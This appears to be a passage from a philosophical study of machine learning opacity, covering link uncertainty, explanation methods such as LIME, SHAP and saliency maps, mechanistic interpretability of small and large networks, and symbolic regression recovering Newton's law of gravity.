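Räz and Beisbart are more persuasive when they say that link uncertainty and ignorance about the network can't be neatly separated. Doctors' knowledge of melanoma wasn't enough to establish the link for the skin classifier, because somebody also had to notice the rulers in the images. Sullivan has since come close to accepting this. In *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem*, she writes that the high-level features a model relies on and the outside support for them are what matter, and that techniques for interpreting networks can identify those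 features. The remaining disagreement is largely about how well these techniques work.

Räz and Beisbart allow that people can gain some objectual understanding from a network. In their view, understanding why something happens also requires having something close to the correct explanation.

Michael Tamir and Elay Shech also think Sullivan's idea of irrelevant detail needs refining. They argue that some of a network's details are more like the connections a map shows between places, which matter, than the color of its ink, which doesn't. Sullivan, in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, replies that no detail is relevant or irrelevant in itself. The choice of programming language, for example, makes no difference to someone studying disease, but it may matter to an engineer who wants to know why a system crashes.

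They also distinguish two kinds of link uncertainty. In the first, the data may not represent what people think they represent, as when a diagnosis in a hospital record reflects how carefully doctors looked. In the second, the data may represent the right thing, but there isn't enough evidence that the model is empirically connected to it. Sullivan mostly welcomes this distinction.

Sullivan disagrees with Tamir and Shech about what such models help people understand. They think the models help people understand relationships between features in the data, and that it is a mistake to expect a model to explain why a feature predicts an outcome. Sullivan answers that scientists use relationships in data to learn about the world. A model can lead them to a possible explanation, and further research can then show whether it is correct. Tamir and Shech could accept most of this, since the further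 research, rather than the model, would provide the causal explanation.

### Patterns without a mechanism

Sullivan has since taken the comparison with Schelling further, arguing in *Do ML models represent their targets?* that machine learning models in science work as highly idealised toy models. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks the comparison makes people expect too much explanation from these models. She sees them as phenomenological models, which are firmly based on observations but leave the underlying mechanism uncertain. The builders of Deep Patient had evidence from hundreds of thousands of patients but no mechanism, whereas Schelling had a mechanism and needed evidence that it operates in real cities.

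A formula from the history of physics illustrates this kind of model. In 1885 the Swiss schoolteacher Johann Balmer found that the wavelengths of the visible light from hydrogen, in nanometres, fit

λ = 364.6 × n² / (n² − 4)

For n = 3 the formula gives 656, which is red light, and for n = 4 it gives 486, which is blue-green. Balmer didn't know why it worked. In 1913 Niels Bohr derived the formula from a model of the atom in which an electron gives off light when it drops to a lower orbit. He could also calculate the constant from quantities such as the electron's charge and mass, which physicists had measured in other ways. This gave the formula indirect confirmation in addition to the direct confirmation it already had.

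Jensen's description fits the troublesome cases better than Sullivan's does. The skin classifier found a real connection between rulers and cancer, and Deep Patient probably found one between tests and later diagnoses. People didn't know what produced these connections. But Balmer's formula also supports Gillies, because Bohr could see what he had to derive. If Balmer had left him a trained network that predicted the same wavelengths, Bohr would have had to find the formula first.

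Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, make a similar comparison and argue that building a machine learning model mostly doesn't depend on the theory of the subject, although some theory still enters in a weak sense. Deep Patient fits this quite well, since a doctor edited the list of diseases but the researchers didn't have to know what causes any of them.

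It is hard to infer a mechanism from a successful forecast without a theory. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, argues that in the kind of data where machine learning does best, many incompatible mechanisms produce practically the same relationships. If so, neither accurate predictions nor a coherent story is good evidence that anyone has found the right mechanism.

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 patients who have many tests one year are diagnosed with a certain disease the next year, compared with 20 of every 1,000 who have few tests. The first group may be sicker, with symptoms that led doctors to order the tests. Or the disease may affect 100 in 1,000 patients in both groups, with doctors missing four out of five cases among patients they rarely test. The records are the same in either case, so a network trained on them would make the same forecasts.

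Another million records collected in the same way wouldn't show which account is right. But if a hospital examined everyone thoroughly, it would find 20 cases per 1,000 in the rarely tested group according to the first account, and 100 according to the second.

### From the data to a rationale

Gillies accepts a good deal of this. In *Deep Learning and Knowledge* he equates link uncertainty with low empirical confirmation, and he agrees that knowing the training data can help reduce it. People prepared the data and understand them in terms of what they already know, and some of that knowledge carries over to the network. But equating link uncertainty with low confirmation isn't quite right. The horse classifier had plenty of direct confirmation from its test photographs but lacked indirect confirmation, and its link to real horses was still very weak.

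He suggests improving Deep Patient by restricting its data to known causes of each disease. A version for diabetes might keep weight and family history but drop the number of tests. This would remove some proxies, but it would also give up much of the hope of discovering unknown causes, which is one reason to train a network on 41,072 items.

Even so, Gillies thinks that knowledge of the data usually doesn't provide a rationale. Search tools have slightly eased his worry about the vast training data of language models. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, which finds passages in its models' training text that match an answer word for word. A matching passage shows that the model could have copied the words, but not that it did or that the passage is true. Outsiders can't search the training text of most commercial models.

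By the five tests, knowledge of the training data is most useful for showing where a result fails. Someone who knows that a classifier learned from photographs of white skin has good reason to distrust it on darker skin. Such knowledge is much less exact than the formula for sunset, and it covers only the gaps people have noticed. It doesn't explain the result, and it can't support the result beyond the cases it was learned from, because it is about those cases.

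Outside evidence can provide both a claim that people can follow and reason to think it correct. If the neurologist's investigation succeeds, she will be able to say that muscle activity in dream sleep is often an early sign of Parkinson's. Researchers have tested this claim on patients unconnected with SleepFM, so she also has reason to believe it. It explains less than a full rationale would, because an early sign isn't a cause. For a full rationale, she would need to add what is known about how the disease develops. In many patients, it seems to damage the parts of the brainstem that keep dreamers still, and only later to affect waking movement.

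She could then look for the sign in a patient's recording. If it is there, she has the beginnings of a rationale for the forecast, even if SleepFM reached the forecast in some other way. If the forecast is just as high for a patient whose muscles go limp as they should, the evidence about muscle activity doesn't support it, and she can rely only on the network's record on past patients.

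## Explaining how a network reaches its output

Even if the neurologist finds muscle activity in a patient's dream sleep, she doesn't know whether SleepFM used it in its forecast. If the network responded to the effects of a drug instead, it may miss a patient who doesn't take the drug. To find out, she needs a faithful explanation of the network, meaning one that identifies what actually produced the output.

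Researchers can treat the network as a black box, feed it altered inputs and fit a simple explanation to the results. This is fairly quick and works with almost any model, but the explanation may be misleading. Or they can examine the network's internal workings to find out what its parts do, which can give much better evidence but takes a great deal of work even for a tiny network.

### Fitting a simple account from outside

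A well-known outside method is LIME ("local interpretable model-agnostic explanations"). In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) accept that nobody can describe a whole large model both simply and accurately, but they hope that a simple description will do for its behaviour close to one case. For a photograph that a network labels "wolf", the method works as follows.

1. Divide the photograph into patches of similar pixels.
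2. Make thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Run the network on every copy and record the probability it gives to "wolf".
4. Give more weight to the copies that are closer to the original.
5. Fit a weighted sum of the patches to the recorded probabilities, using only a small number of patches, such as ten.

The patches with the largest positive weights are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

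L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the network, z is an altered copy, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros that records which patches remain in it. The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the copy's distance D from the original grows, and σ sets how fast. L therefore measures how much g's outputs differ from the network's near the original photograph. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, and in practice it rules out any g with more than the permitted number of patches.

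A local account leaves out how a network behaves farther away. Suppose a network has learned to multiply two numbers, x and y, and someone fits a linear account in a very small neighbourhood of one point. Near x = 1, y = 3, the best account is 3x + y − 3. Near x = 3, y = 1, it is x + 3y − 3. Each is accurate near its own point. At x = 1.1, y = 3.1, for instance, the first formula gives 3.4 and the true product is 3.41. But at x = 3, y = 1, the same formula gives 7, and the true product is 3.

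Someone who had only the account at (1, 3) would think that x matters three times as much as y, while someone who had only the account at (3, 1) would think the reverse. Neither formula states the rule. A reader who collected many of these accounts might notice that the number in front of x always equals y, and guess that the network multiplies the two. Symbolic regression automates the search for such a formula. Nobody could find such a pattern by eye in Deep Patient, which has 41,072 inputs.

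Local accounts can still expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts in a Christian newsgroup from posts in an atheist one, and it classified 94% of new posts correctly. LIME showed that it relied on header words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were from the atheist group. On a separate collection of religious and atheist websites, the classifier was right only 57.3% of the time.

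They then removed many of the misleading words and trained another classifier. The new classifier did worse on the newsgroups (88.6%) but better on the websites (69.0%), so anyone who chose by the newsgroup score would have picked the wrong one. People recruited online, who were not machine learning experts, mostly picked the better classifier after looking at explanations for a handful of posts.

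In their best-known experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. In the 20 training photographs, every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so the classifier learned to predict "wolf" whenever it detected snow or a light background. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were correct, and the other two labelled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky.

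At first, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. A few may have changed their minds just because the researchers asked the same questions again, but the change is large. The students had learned something true about the classifier and lost a reason to believe its answers, since snow on the ground doesn't make an animal a wolf.

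LIME can miss some of the reasons for an output because it can only explain the output using parts someone has chosen, such as patches of an image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". No patch explains the label, because the sepia tone covers the whole photograph.

### Sharing out the output among the inputs

Another popular method, SHAP, uses an idea that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution to the output over all the orders in which one could add the features.

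SmartCredit gives Lucie a credit score of 550. The other figures in this example are invented. A typical applicant scores 700. Changing only the payment history to include Lucie's late payments gives 640, changing only the income to her low income gives 680, and changing both gives 550. Adding the late payments first lowers the score by 60 points, while adding them after the income lowers it by 130 (from 680 to 550). Their Shapley value is the average of these two changes, −95. The low income lowers the score by 20 points if added first and 90 if added second, so its Shapley value is −55.

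The two values add up to −150, which is the difference between Lucie and the typical applicant. Mathematicians call this property completeness, and it makes Shapley values look like an itemised bill. Ten features can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so programs usually estimate the values.

Each input's Shapley value depends on what we compare Lucie with. For example, in the network that multiplies x and y, if we compare the point (1, 3) with (0, 0), each input gets a Shapley value of 1.5. If we compare it with (1, 1), x gets zero and y gets 2, because x is the same at both points. Yet doubling x at (1, 3) would double the output, so a Shapley value of zero doesn't mean that the input has no influence.

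People often use Shapley values to judge whether a feature affects an outcome. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) mentions a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to show that certain entry criteria had no effect on a trial's overall survival result. The paper proves that such inferences are not justified in general.

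Suppose a model scores people on income alone and gives 500 to a typical income of 20,000. An applicant who earns 40,000 gets 550, so the Shapley value of her income is +50. The score might rise steadily with income and keep rising beyond 40,000, or it might rise to 600 at an income of 30,000 and then fall to 550 at 40,000 and keep falling. The Shapley value is +50 in both cases, but a pay rise would improve her score in the first and reduce it in the second.

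The proof works in much the same way. Without changing how a model behaves near a case, one can change how it behaves further away to make the method assign the feature any value. This holds for every method that has both completeness and linearity. Linearity requires that features that don't interact get the same values together as they would separately. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another common method, have both properties.

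Suppose someone uses these values to test whether a model has a certain behaviour. The test's sensitivity is the chance that it detects the behaviour when it is there, and its specificity is the chance that it gives no alarm when it isn't, each taken for the worst possible model. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin reaches this limit, since it gives 0.5 for both. If a test always detected at least 90% of cases, the highest rate of correct negative results it could guarantee among the others would be 10%.

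Because a theorem about the worst possible model might not matter much for the models people actually train, Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on ordinary data. They tested whether each method's results could be used to predict if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and if the output depended on the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. LIME and some other local methods sometimes did better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

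They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly. If Lucie wants to know whether a higher income would help, the bank can rerun her application with a higher income. This answers her question faithfully, as long as she could raise her income without changing anything else the model uses. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly traces the failures of these methods to people using them for questions the methods weren't designed to answer, including questions about causes.

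### Testing heat maps

For images, developers often color each pixel by its estimated importance to the output. These heat maps tend to look convincing because they trace the outline of the object. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on the network at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. A network with random weights has learned nothing about birds, so a faithful map of a bird photograph should change a great deal.

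The maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without any training. Integrated Gradients gave an intermediate result. The bird remained visible in its maps after several layers had been randomised, but the signs of the values no longer matched the original map. Grad-CAM passed the test, as did plain gradients, which measure how a small change in each pixel would affect the output.

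In another test, the researchers used networks that had memorised shuffled labels, like those in Chiyuan Zhang's experiment. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of each handwritten digit, so someone looking at the map would have no reason to suspect that the network had never learned what a zero looks like.

A weakness of these tests is that almost any map will highlight a single object on a plain background. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on images with two objects, only one of which determines the right label. Guided backpropagation passed the two-object tests too, so the original tests rank the methods poorly. The original tests still show that a map can look right when the network has learned nothing.

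Later comparisons haven't produced a stable ranking either. In *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), eight of eleven methods scored at least 0.92 at placing the map's brightest point on the object in tests on one older network, but the plain gradient methods fell to between 0.58 and 0.67 on several newer designs. Even a perfect score may only show that the brightest point was near the middle of the picture.

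A faithful map also probably shouldn't always highlight the object. The horse classifier relied on a watermark, so a faithful map would have highlighted the watermark and scored poorly.

### When explanations disagree

Professional users run into these problems at work. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had found that the methods disagreed. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another. In a separate survey of 24 data scientists, 86% of the answers showed people either settling such disagreements by a rule of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method, or not knowing how to settle them.

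These samples are small. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites the interviews as a large study in which 84% of users encountered conflicting explanations, but that 84% was 21 people. The paper has better evidence from a benchmark called LATEC, which compared 17 methods on 20 measures of quality. The measures conflicted, so the ranking of the methods depended on the measure used.

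One solution is to test explanation methods on cases where people already know the right explanation. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) do this with artificial images, tables and time series. They remove one component of an input, such as a bird's wings, and record how much the network's output changes. Artificial data lets them remove it cleanly, whereas cutting the wings out of a real photograph leaves a hole that may itself affect the network. They then compare the change in output with the importance each method assigns to the component. Nine widely used methods showed significant limitations even under these conditions.

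This seems the best kind of test available, but its standard of correctness is also a choice. At the point (1, 3), setting either input of the multiplying network to zero reduces the output by 3, so by this measure both inputs have an importance of 3. LIME gave them 3 and 1, and the Shapley values were 1.5 each. Each pair correctly answers a different question about the network. Some of the disagreement that troubled the data scientists is probably harmless in this way, though nobody can tell that from the numbers alone.

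The methods have some value. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compares SHAP and LIME on two standard datasets, using a score that would be about 0 for random explanations and 1 for perfect agreement. For California house prices, SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME 0.71. For wine quality, which depends on eleven chemical measurements that vary together, they scored only 0.29 and 0.31. A bank or hospital would therefore have to test a method on its own model and data before relying on it.

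Miró-Nicolau and colleagues state that they want to identify the inputs that affect the model, even if the model has learned a spurious connection, rather than the inputs that matter in the world. A perfect score on their test would show that an explanation is faithful to the model, but the explanation might still contain no part of a rationale.

### A network that adds on a clock face

The outside methods only estimate what influences a network, but for one small network, researchers worked out the procedure it uses. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small version of the kind of network behind language models to add numbers modulo 113. In this arithmetic, totals start again from zero when they reach 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37.

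There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and the researchers used 30% of them for training. The network soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the others. It became nearly perfect on the others only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. This delayed success, which researchers call grokking, suggested that the network had first memorised the answers and later found a method.

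The method treats numbers as angles. If 113 steps make a full circle, each step is about 3.19 degrees. Then 100 corresponds to 318.6 degrees and 50 to 159.3 degrees. Together they make 477.9 degrees, which is the same direction as 117.9 degrees, the angle for 37. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines two angles A and B using the rules from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

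sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

The network then calculates cos(A + B − C) for each possible answer, where C is that answer's angle. This is largest, at 1, when C points in the same direction as A + B, so the right answer gets the highest score.

The trained network uses five circles, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 steps apart instead of one. With a single circle, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. For example, when the right answer is 37, 45 scores 0.998 on the 14-step circle but −0.99 on the 35-step circle. If all five circles count equally, 37 gets a total of 5 and 45 gets only about 1.4.

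Nanda and colleagues supported this account with four kinds of evidence. First, the weights and the activity of the neurons rose and fell in regular waves, as expected if numbers went round a circle. Second, the part of the network that turns neuron activity into answers matched the predicted cosines and sines almost exactly, and the formula with five circles accounted for 95% of the variation in the final scores.

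They also found that 433 of the 512 neurons in the main layer could be closely approximated with waves from only one of the circles. Finally, they tested what happened when parts of the computation were removed. The network's errors grew sharply when they removed any one of the five frequencies, but the measure of error fell by 70% when they removed everything except these frequencies from the output. If the account were only a convenient summary, that last removal should have increased the error.

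The account also explained why the network succeeded on new sums only late in training. The clock method had been forming gradually while the score on new sums stayed low. The score jumped when training removed the memorised answers, which had been interfering with the method. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) therefore takes the case as evidence that examining the inside of a network can explain how it learns as well as what it does after training.

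*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that later studies found different training settings could lead a network to a different mechanism for the same sums, and that simpler networks used many more frequencies than the one Nanda's team had studied. An explanation of one network may therefore be false of another that gives the same answers. Researchers were still working on why training produces these waves when *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offered an explanation for two-layer networks.

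### Looking inside large models

Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that analysing their network took a lot of work by hand, though it had only a little over 200,000 weights and performed a single task. A large language model has many billions of weights and performs many tasks. Its neurons are also hard to interpret individually, because the same neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

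To get around this, researchers train a second network to describe the model's activity as a combination of a few "features" from a list that may contain millions. They work out what a feature stands for by looking at the texts that activate it. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used such features to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at particular answers.

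One prompt called for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features connected with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model first worked out the state and then its capital, because the replacement wouldn't have had this effect if the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

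For 36 + 59, the researchers found one path in the model that estimated the sum and another that computed its last digit, though the model's explanation described a different method. This method and the clock method both give correct sums, but neither resembles what children learn at school.

Another of their prompts, closer to the neurologist's problem, described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, pain on the upper right side of the abdomen and slightly abnormal liver tests. The model had to suggest one other symptom to ask about, and it suggested disturbed vision. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active inside the model although the prompt had not mentioned the condition. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model suggested a different symptom.

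Lindsey and colleagues reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Those prompts were mostly short, and people also use the model on long documents and computer programs, so the result does not show that the method can explain a quarter of what the model does. Even a short prompt could take a few hours to analyse.

The researchers also trace a replacement, in which features stand in for some of the model's parts, rather than the model itself. In companion work on a smaller model, the replacement produced the same next word as the original only about half the time. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add corrections that make the two agree, but nobody can say what the corrections mean. An explanation could look complete and still leave out something important that happened in the uninterpreted part.

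Some researchers have lowered their aims. In 2025 a team at Google DeepMind led by Nanda found that features of this kind did worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests. By the end of the year the team had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to work whose usefulness it could measure on practical tasks.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tests whether SHAP, an outside method, can pick out the important features inside a model, which would save effort. For each of 116 features, it compares the importance SHAP assigns with the effect of changing the feature. The correlation was about 0.26, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, so SHAP gave a weak indication of which features mattered. For the direction of the effect, the correlation was indistinguishable from zero, so SHAP gave no useful indication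 of whether a feature pushed the output up or down.

### From an explanation of the network to a rationale

For the clock, the explanation of the network does provide a rationale for its answers. Anyone who knows some trigonometry can follow it, and it explains why 37 gets the highest score. The rules for cosines and sines are theorems, proved independently of the sums used in training, and they show that the method works for every pair of numbers. The trained network only approximates the method, but one can check its answers to all 12,769 sums.

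The rationale depends on those theorems as well as on what the researchers found inside the network. A similar network trained on sums that were all one too high, so that 100 + 50 gave 38, could have learned the same method with every answer rotated by one step. Researchers could have explained that network just as completely and faithfully, and confirmed the explanation by the same experiments, even though its answers were wrong.

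An account of a network therefore becomes a rationale for its result only when people can connect what the network computes to facts about the world, or to a proof. Doctors can make this connection for the pregnant patient because they know from medicine that pre-eclampsia would explain her blood pressure, pain and liver tests, and that it can also disturb vision. They can then check further whether she has the condition. The researchers' findings about the model were useful because they drew attention to a rationale already known in medicine.

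Finding a rationale would be much harder with a feature that nobody recognises, like the one Boge imagines in particle physics. If researchers traced SleepFM's forecasts to an unknown pattern in the brain signals, they would have a faithful explanation of the forecasts, but no rationale until they found out how the pattern is related to the disease.

### Whether explanation is the right aim

In *Axe the X in XAI* (XAI is short for "explainable AI"), the philosopher Andrés Páez argues that researchers should stop describing their aim as explanation. He disagrees with Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher, who claimed in 2021 that deep networks are as explainable as anything else in science. In their view, an explanation is still an explanation when it becomes more complicated. To explain why a network put an image in a certain class, one could list the values in the image and all the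 network's weights, and deduce the output from these.

Páez objects that a list of one network's weights is only a long description of a particular thing, whereas the philosopher Carl Hempel's classic account requires this sort of deduction to include a general law. Explanations must also be true, and Páez says nobody can check which weights a network is using, because they are hidden and many different sets of weights would give equally accurate predictions.

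His point about laws is good and resembles Beisbart's doubt about whether a weather network's function contains a law. The argument about hidden weights is weak. Many sets of weights could have done the same job, but the computer runs only one, and its owner can read it from the disk. Nanda's team, for example, examined every part of their network.

Páez also denies that networks contain mechanisms in the sense that cells or clocks do. A mechanism has parts that act on each other physically, whereas a network is a series of calculations. The circuits that run the network do act physically, but knowing what they do wouldn't help anyone understand the calculations.

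Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, defends the opposite view. He thinks people can explain a network the way biologists explain an organ, by dividing it into parts, finding out what each part does, and showing how the parts together produce the behaviour. The parts can be single neurons or larger groups that form during training without anyone designing them. He treats neurons as abstract descriptions of pieces of hardware, though he admits this needs more discussion.

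His main example is a group of curve-detecting neurons in an image network called InceptionV1. In 2021 Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI traced how early neurons that respond to simple stripes feed neurons that respond to lines, which in turn feed the curve detectors. They then used their account to build curve detectors from scratch, which is fairly strong evidence that they had understood the original ones.

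The experiments on the clock network also support Rabiza's view. The researchers predicted from their account which components the network needed, removed the others, and found that it still worked. Biologists reason similarly when they disable a gene. Calling the result a mechanism seems to lose nothing, even if its parts are mathematical. For large models, though, Rabiza's strategy is still mostly a research plan.

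Páez proposes understanding in place of explanation, and he measures it by what people can do. Someone understands a network if they can predict its behaviour in new cases, fix it, or say how a different input would change its output. Many explanation methods do badly by this standard. He cites a 2020 experiment by Ahmed Alqaraawi and colleagues, in which heat maps helped people very little in predicting a network's output for new images. In another study, people who were told what change would have altered a system's advice were no better at predicting that advice than people given no explanation.

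Páez prefers surrogate models, such as a short decision tree that imitates the whole network. He accepts the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's point that a surrogate can't be completely faithful, because if it were, people could use it and discard the network. Rudin herself concludes that people should build readable models in the first place. Páez thinks a surrogate can be "true enough" for its users, a phrase he takes from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. How much it must show about causes depends on the context, and in science it should show a lot.

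His standard is sensible for engineers, and anyone can test whether people meet it. But it measures how well people understand the network, and he says explicitly that the cause of a prediction is different from the cause of what the network predicts. If a diabetes model relied partly on how many tests each patient had received, a good surrogate tree would have a branch for the number of tests. A doctor who had learned the tree could then predict the model's forecast for almost any patient without knowing why any of them would develop diabetes.

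## Extracting laws and concepts that people can test

Bohr could derive Balmer's formula because Balmer had already written it down. When a pattern is hidden inside a network, researchers have to extract it first, and they now have methods for this. They turn part of what the network has learned into a hypothesis about the world. They then test the hypothesis against the world, whereas a surrogate model only has to match the network.

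### Searching for a short formula

In ordinary regression, a researcher chooses the form of a formula, such as a straight line, and a computer finds the numbers that make it fit the data. In symbolic regression, the computer searches for the form as well. The researcher supplies components such as input quantities, constants and arithmetic operations, and the program tries combinations of them.

Suppose a network has learned how strongly two bodies attract each other, and at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 its outputs are 1.00, 0.26, 0.11 and 0.06. The formula 1/r uses three symbols and has an average error of 0.16, while 1/(r × r) uses five symbols and has an average error of 0.003. A cubic polynomial can pass through all four points, but it needs 13 symbols even in a compact form. It also goes badly wrong outside the data, giving −0.38 at a distance of 5, which would mean that the bodies repel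 each other.

Programs for symbolic regression therefore balance a formula's error against its length. One of them, PySR, scores each formula by how much it reduces the error compared with a simpler one, relative to the complexity it adds. In the example, going from 1/r to 1/(r × r) adds two symbols and removes nearly all the error, while the cubic adds another eight to remove the last 0.003. Preferring short formulas assumes that a short formula can describe the subject. This assumption has worked well in physics, but there is less reason to expect a short formula to describe who will get diabetes.

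Even ten symbols can form ten trillion strings of length 13, so no program can try every formula. *Celestial Machine Learning* (2023) distinguishes three main kinds of method. Some fix a list of building blocks in advance and only look for the coefficients. Others, including PySR, start with a random batch of formulas, keep the ones that score well, and swap or alter pieces to make the next batch. A third kind, such as the program AI Feynman, uses a neural network to check whether the unknown formula has properties like symmetry that let it split the search into easier ones.

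### Newton's law from thirty years of orbits

The best-known success is *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), in which Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues started from NASA's record of the positions and velocities of 31 bodies, comprising the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. The record covers 1980 to 2013 in half-hour steps. The team used the first 30 years, about one orbit of Saturn, for training and the last three for checking.

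For each of the 465 pairs of bodies, the network calculates an interaction using the distance and direction from one body to the other and one adjustable number for each body. It then takes three steps to work out how each body accelerates.

1. It gives the second body in each pair the same interaction with the opposite sign. This is Newton's third law, that every force has an equal and opposite reaction.
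2. It adds up all the interactions acting on a body.
3. It divides the total by the body's adjustable number. This is Newton's second law, that acceleration equals force divided by mass, so the adjustable number plays the role of the mass.

Training adjusted the weights and the 31 masses together, except for the Sun's mass, which the researchers set to 1. On the last three years, the network's accelerations had an average error of about 0.2%. But these small errors built up, and the orbits it predicted drifted from the real ones after several months. The masses it learned were wrong by about 9% on average.

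Lemos and colleagues then ran PySR on the part of the network that calculates the interactions. They gave it 500 examples and allowed only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Of more than a hundred million formulas, the one with the highest score had the form

**F** = −G m₁m₂ **r** / r³

Here **r** is the arrow from one body to the other and r is its length. Dividing the arrow by its length leaves only a direction, so the strength of the force falls with the square of the distance, as in Newton's law. When the researchers replaced the network's interaction function with this formula and refitted the masses, the average error in the masses fell to about 1.6%. The predicted orbits became as accurate as those from Newton's law with the true masses.

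So the formula was better than the network it came from. The mass estimates were still poor for Mercury, Venus and several light moons, because a body's mass can't be inferred from its own orbit. The pull on Mercury, for example, is proportional to Mercury's mass, and dividing by that mass to get the acceleration cancels it out. Mercury's mass shows only in its pull on other bodies, and it has no moons. Nobody could have worked out the reason for these errors by reading the network's weights.

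Running the search directly on the orbits would have taken far too long. Training a network is efficient because the computer can calculate which way to adjust each weight. It can't do the same when searching through formulas, so it helps to have the network first isolate the one quantity that needs a formula.

Beisbart called this case "explanation in, explanation out" because the designers had built in so much of Newton's framework. He adds that people had to identify the values inside the network as forces. He still considers the result an achievement, since 31 bodies all pull on one another at once. Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that the result was possible only with these assumptions, and that choices such as using logarithms of distances also helped.

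The objection is correct, but it may prove less than it seems to. Newton also had his laws of motion before he derived the law of gravity from the movements of the planets. Neither he nor the network's designers specified the inverse square, the product of the masses or the masses themselves in advance. The objection does show that the method needs a good framework to start from. Physicists have one for orbits, but nobody has one for Deep Patient's hospital records, and it isn't clear what would take the place of Newton's second and third laws.

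Another advantage of the formula is that people can apply it to arrangements unlike those the network was trained on, where the network is unreliable. When astronomers apply it to galaxies, they find that the outer stars of many move much too fast for the matter that telescopes can detect. Most astronomers conclude that galaxies contain a great deal of unseen matter, while a few think the law should be changed instead.

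### Accurate orbits without the force law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined what a network finds when Newton's laws are not built into it. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, the kind of network behind language models, on ten million simulated series of planetary positions. It learned to predict the next position from the earlier ones, much as a language model predicts the next word.

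The transformer predicted planets' positions very well, with an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems it had not been trained on. (R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average.) Because planets move only a little between observations, a program that always predicts no movement also gets a high R², but the transformer's squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that program's.

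The researchers tested whether the transformer had learned Newtonian mechanics by giving it a new task, predicting the force on a planet. They supplied the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our solar system and trained the transformer a little further to predict the force at the rest. A few examples should have been enough if it already represented orbits in terms of masses, distances and forces, but its predictions were poor.

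They repeated the exercise with the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, then used PySR to look for a formula that fit the transformer's predictions. Five samples gave five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses. Three of the five left out distance.

A poor search could have produced the same nonsense, so the researchers gave a very simple program the true positions, velocities and masses, and had it estimate each force from the two most similar known cases. The same formula search recovered Newton's law from these estimates in all five samples, so the information was sufficient and the search worked.

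Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample. The formulas may not support that conclusion. Symbolic regression always returns a formula, and the researchers had allowed it to use sines, cosines and exponentials. The five samples came from the same transformer and the same set of test systems, so it seems more likely that no short formula fitted the transformer's answers than that it used five laws. Anyone who extracts a formula from a network needs to check that a different sample yields the same formula.

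The researchers also gave three language models of the time a planet's positions at 450 moments, with the force at ten of them, and asked for the missing values. Most of the answers were poor. These models can state Newton's law when asked, but the prompt didn't mention that the numbers were forces. The models therefore had to recognise the law from the numbers, which few physics students would find easy either.

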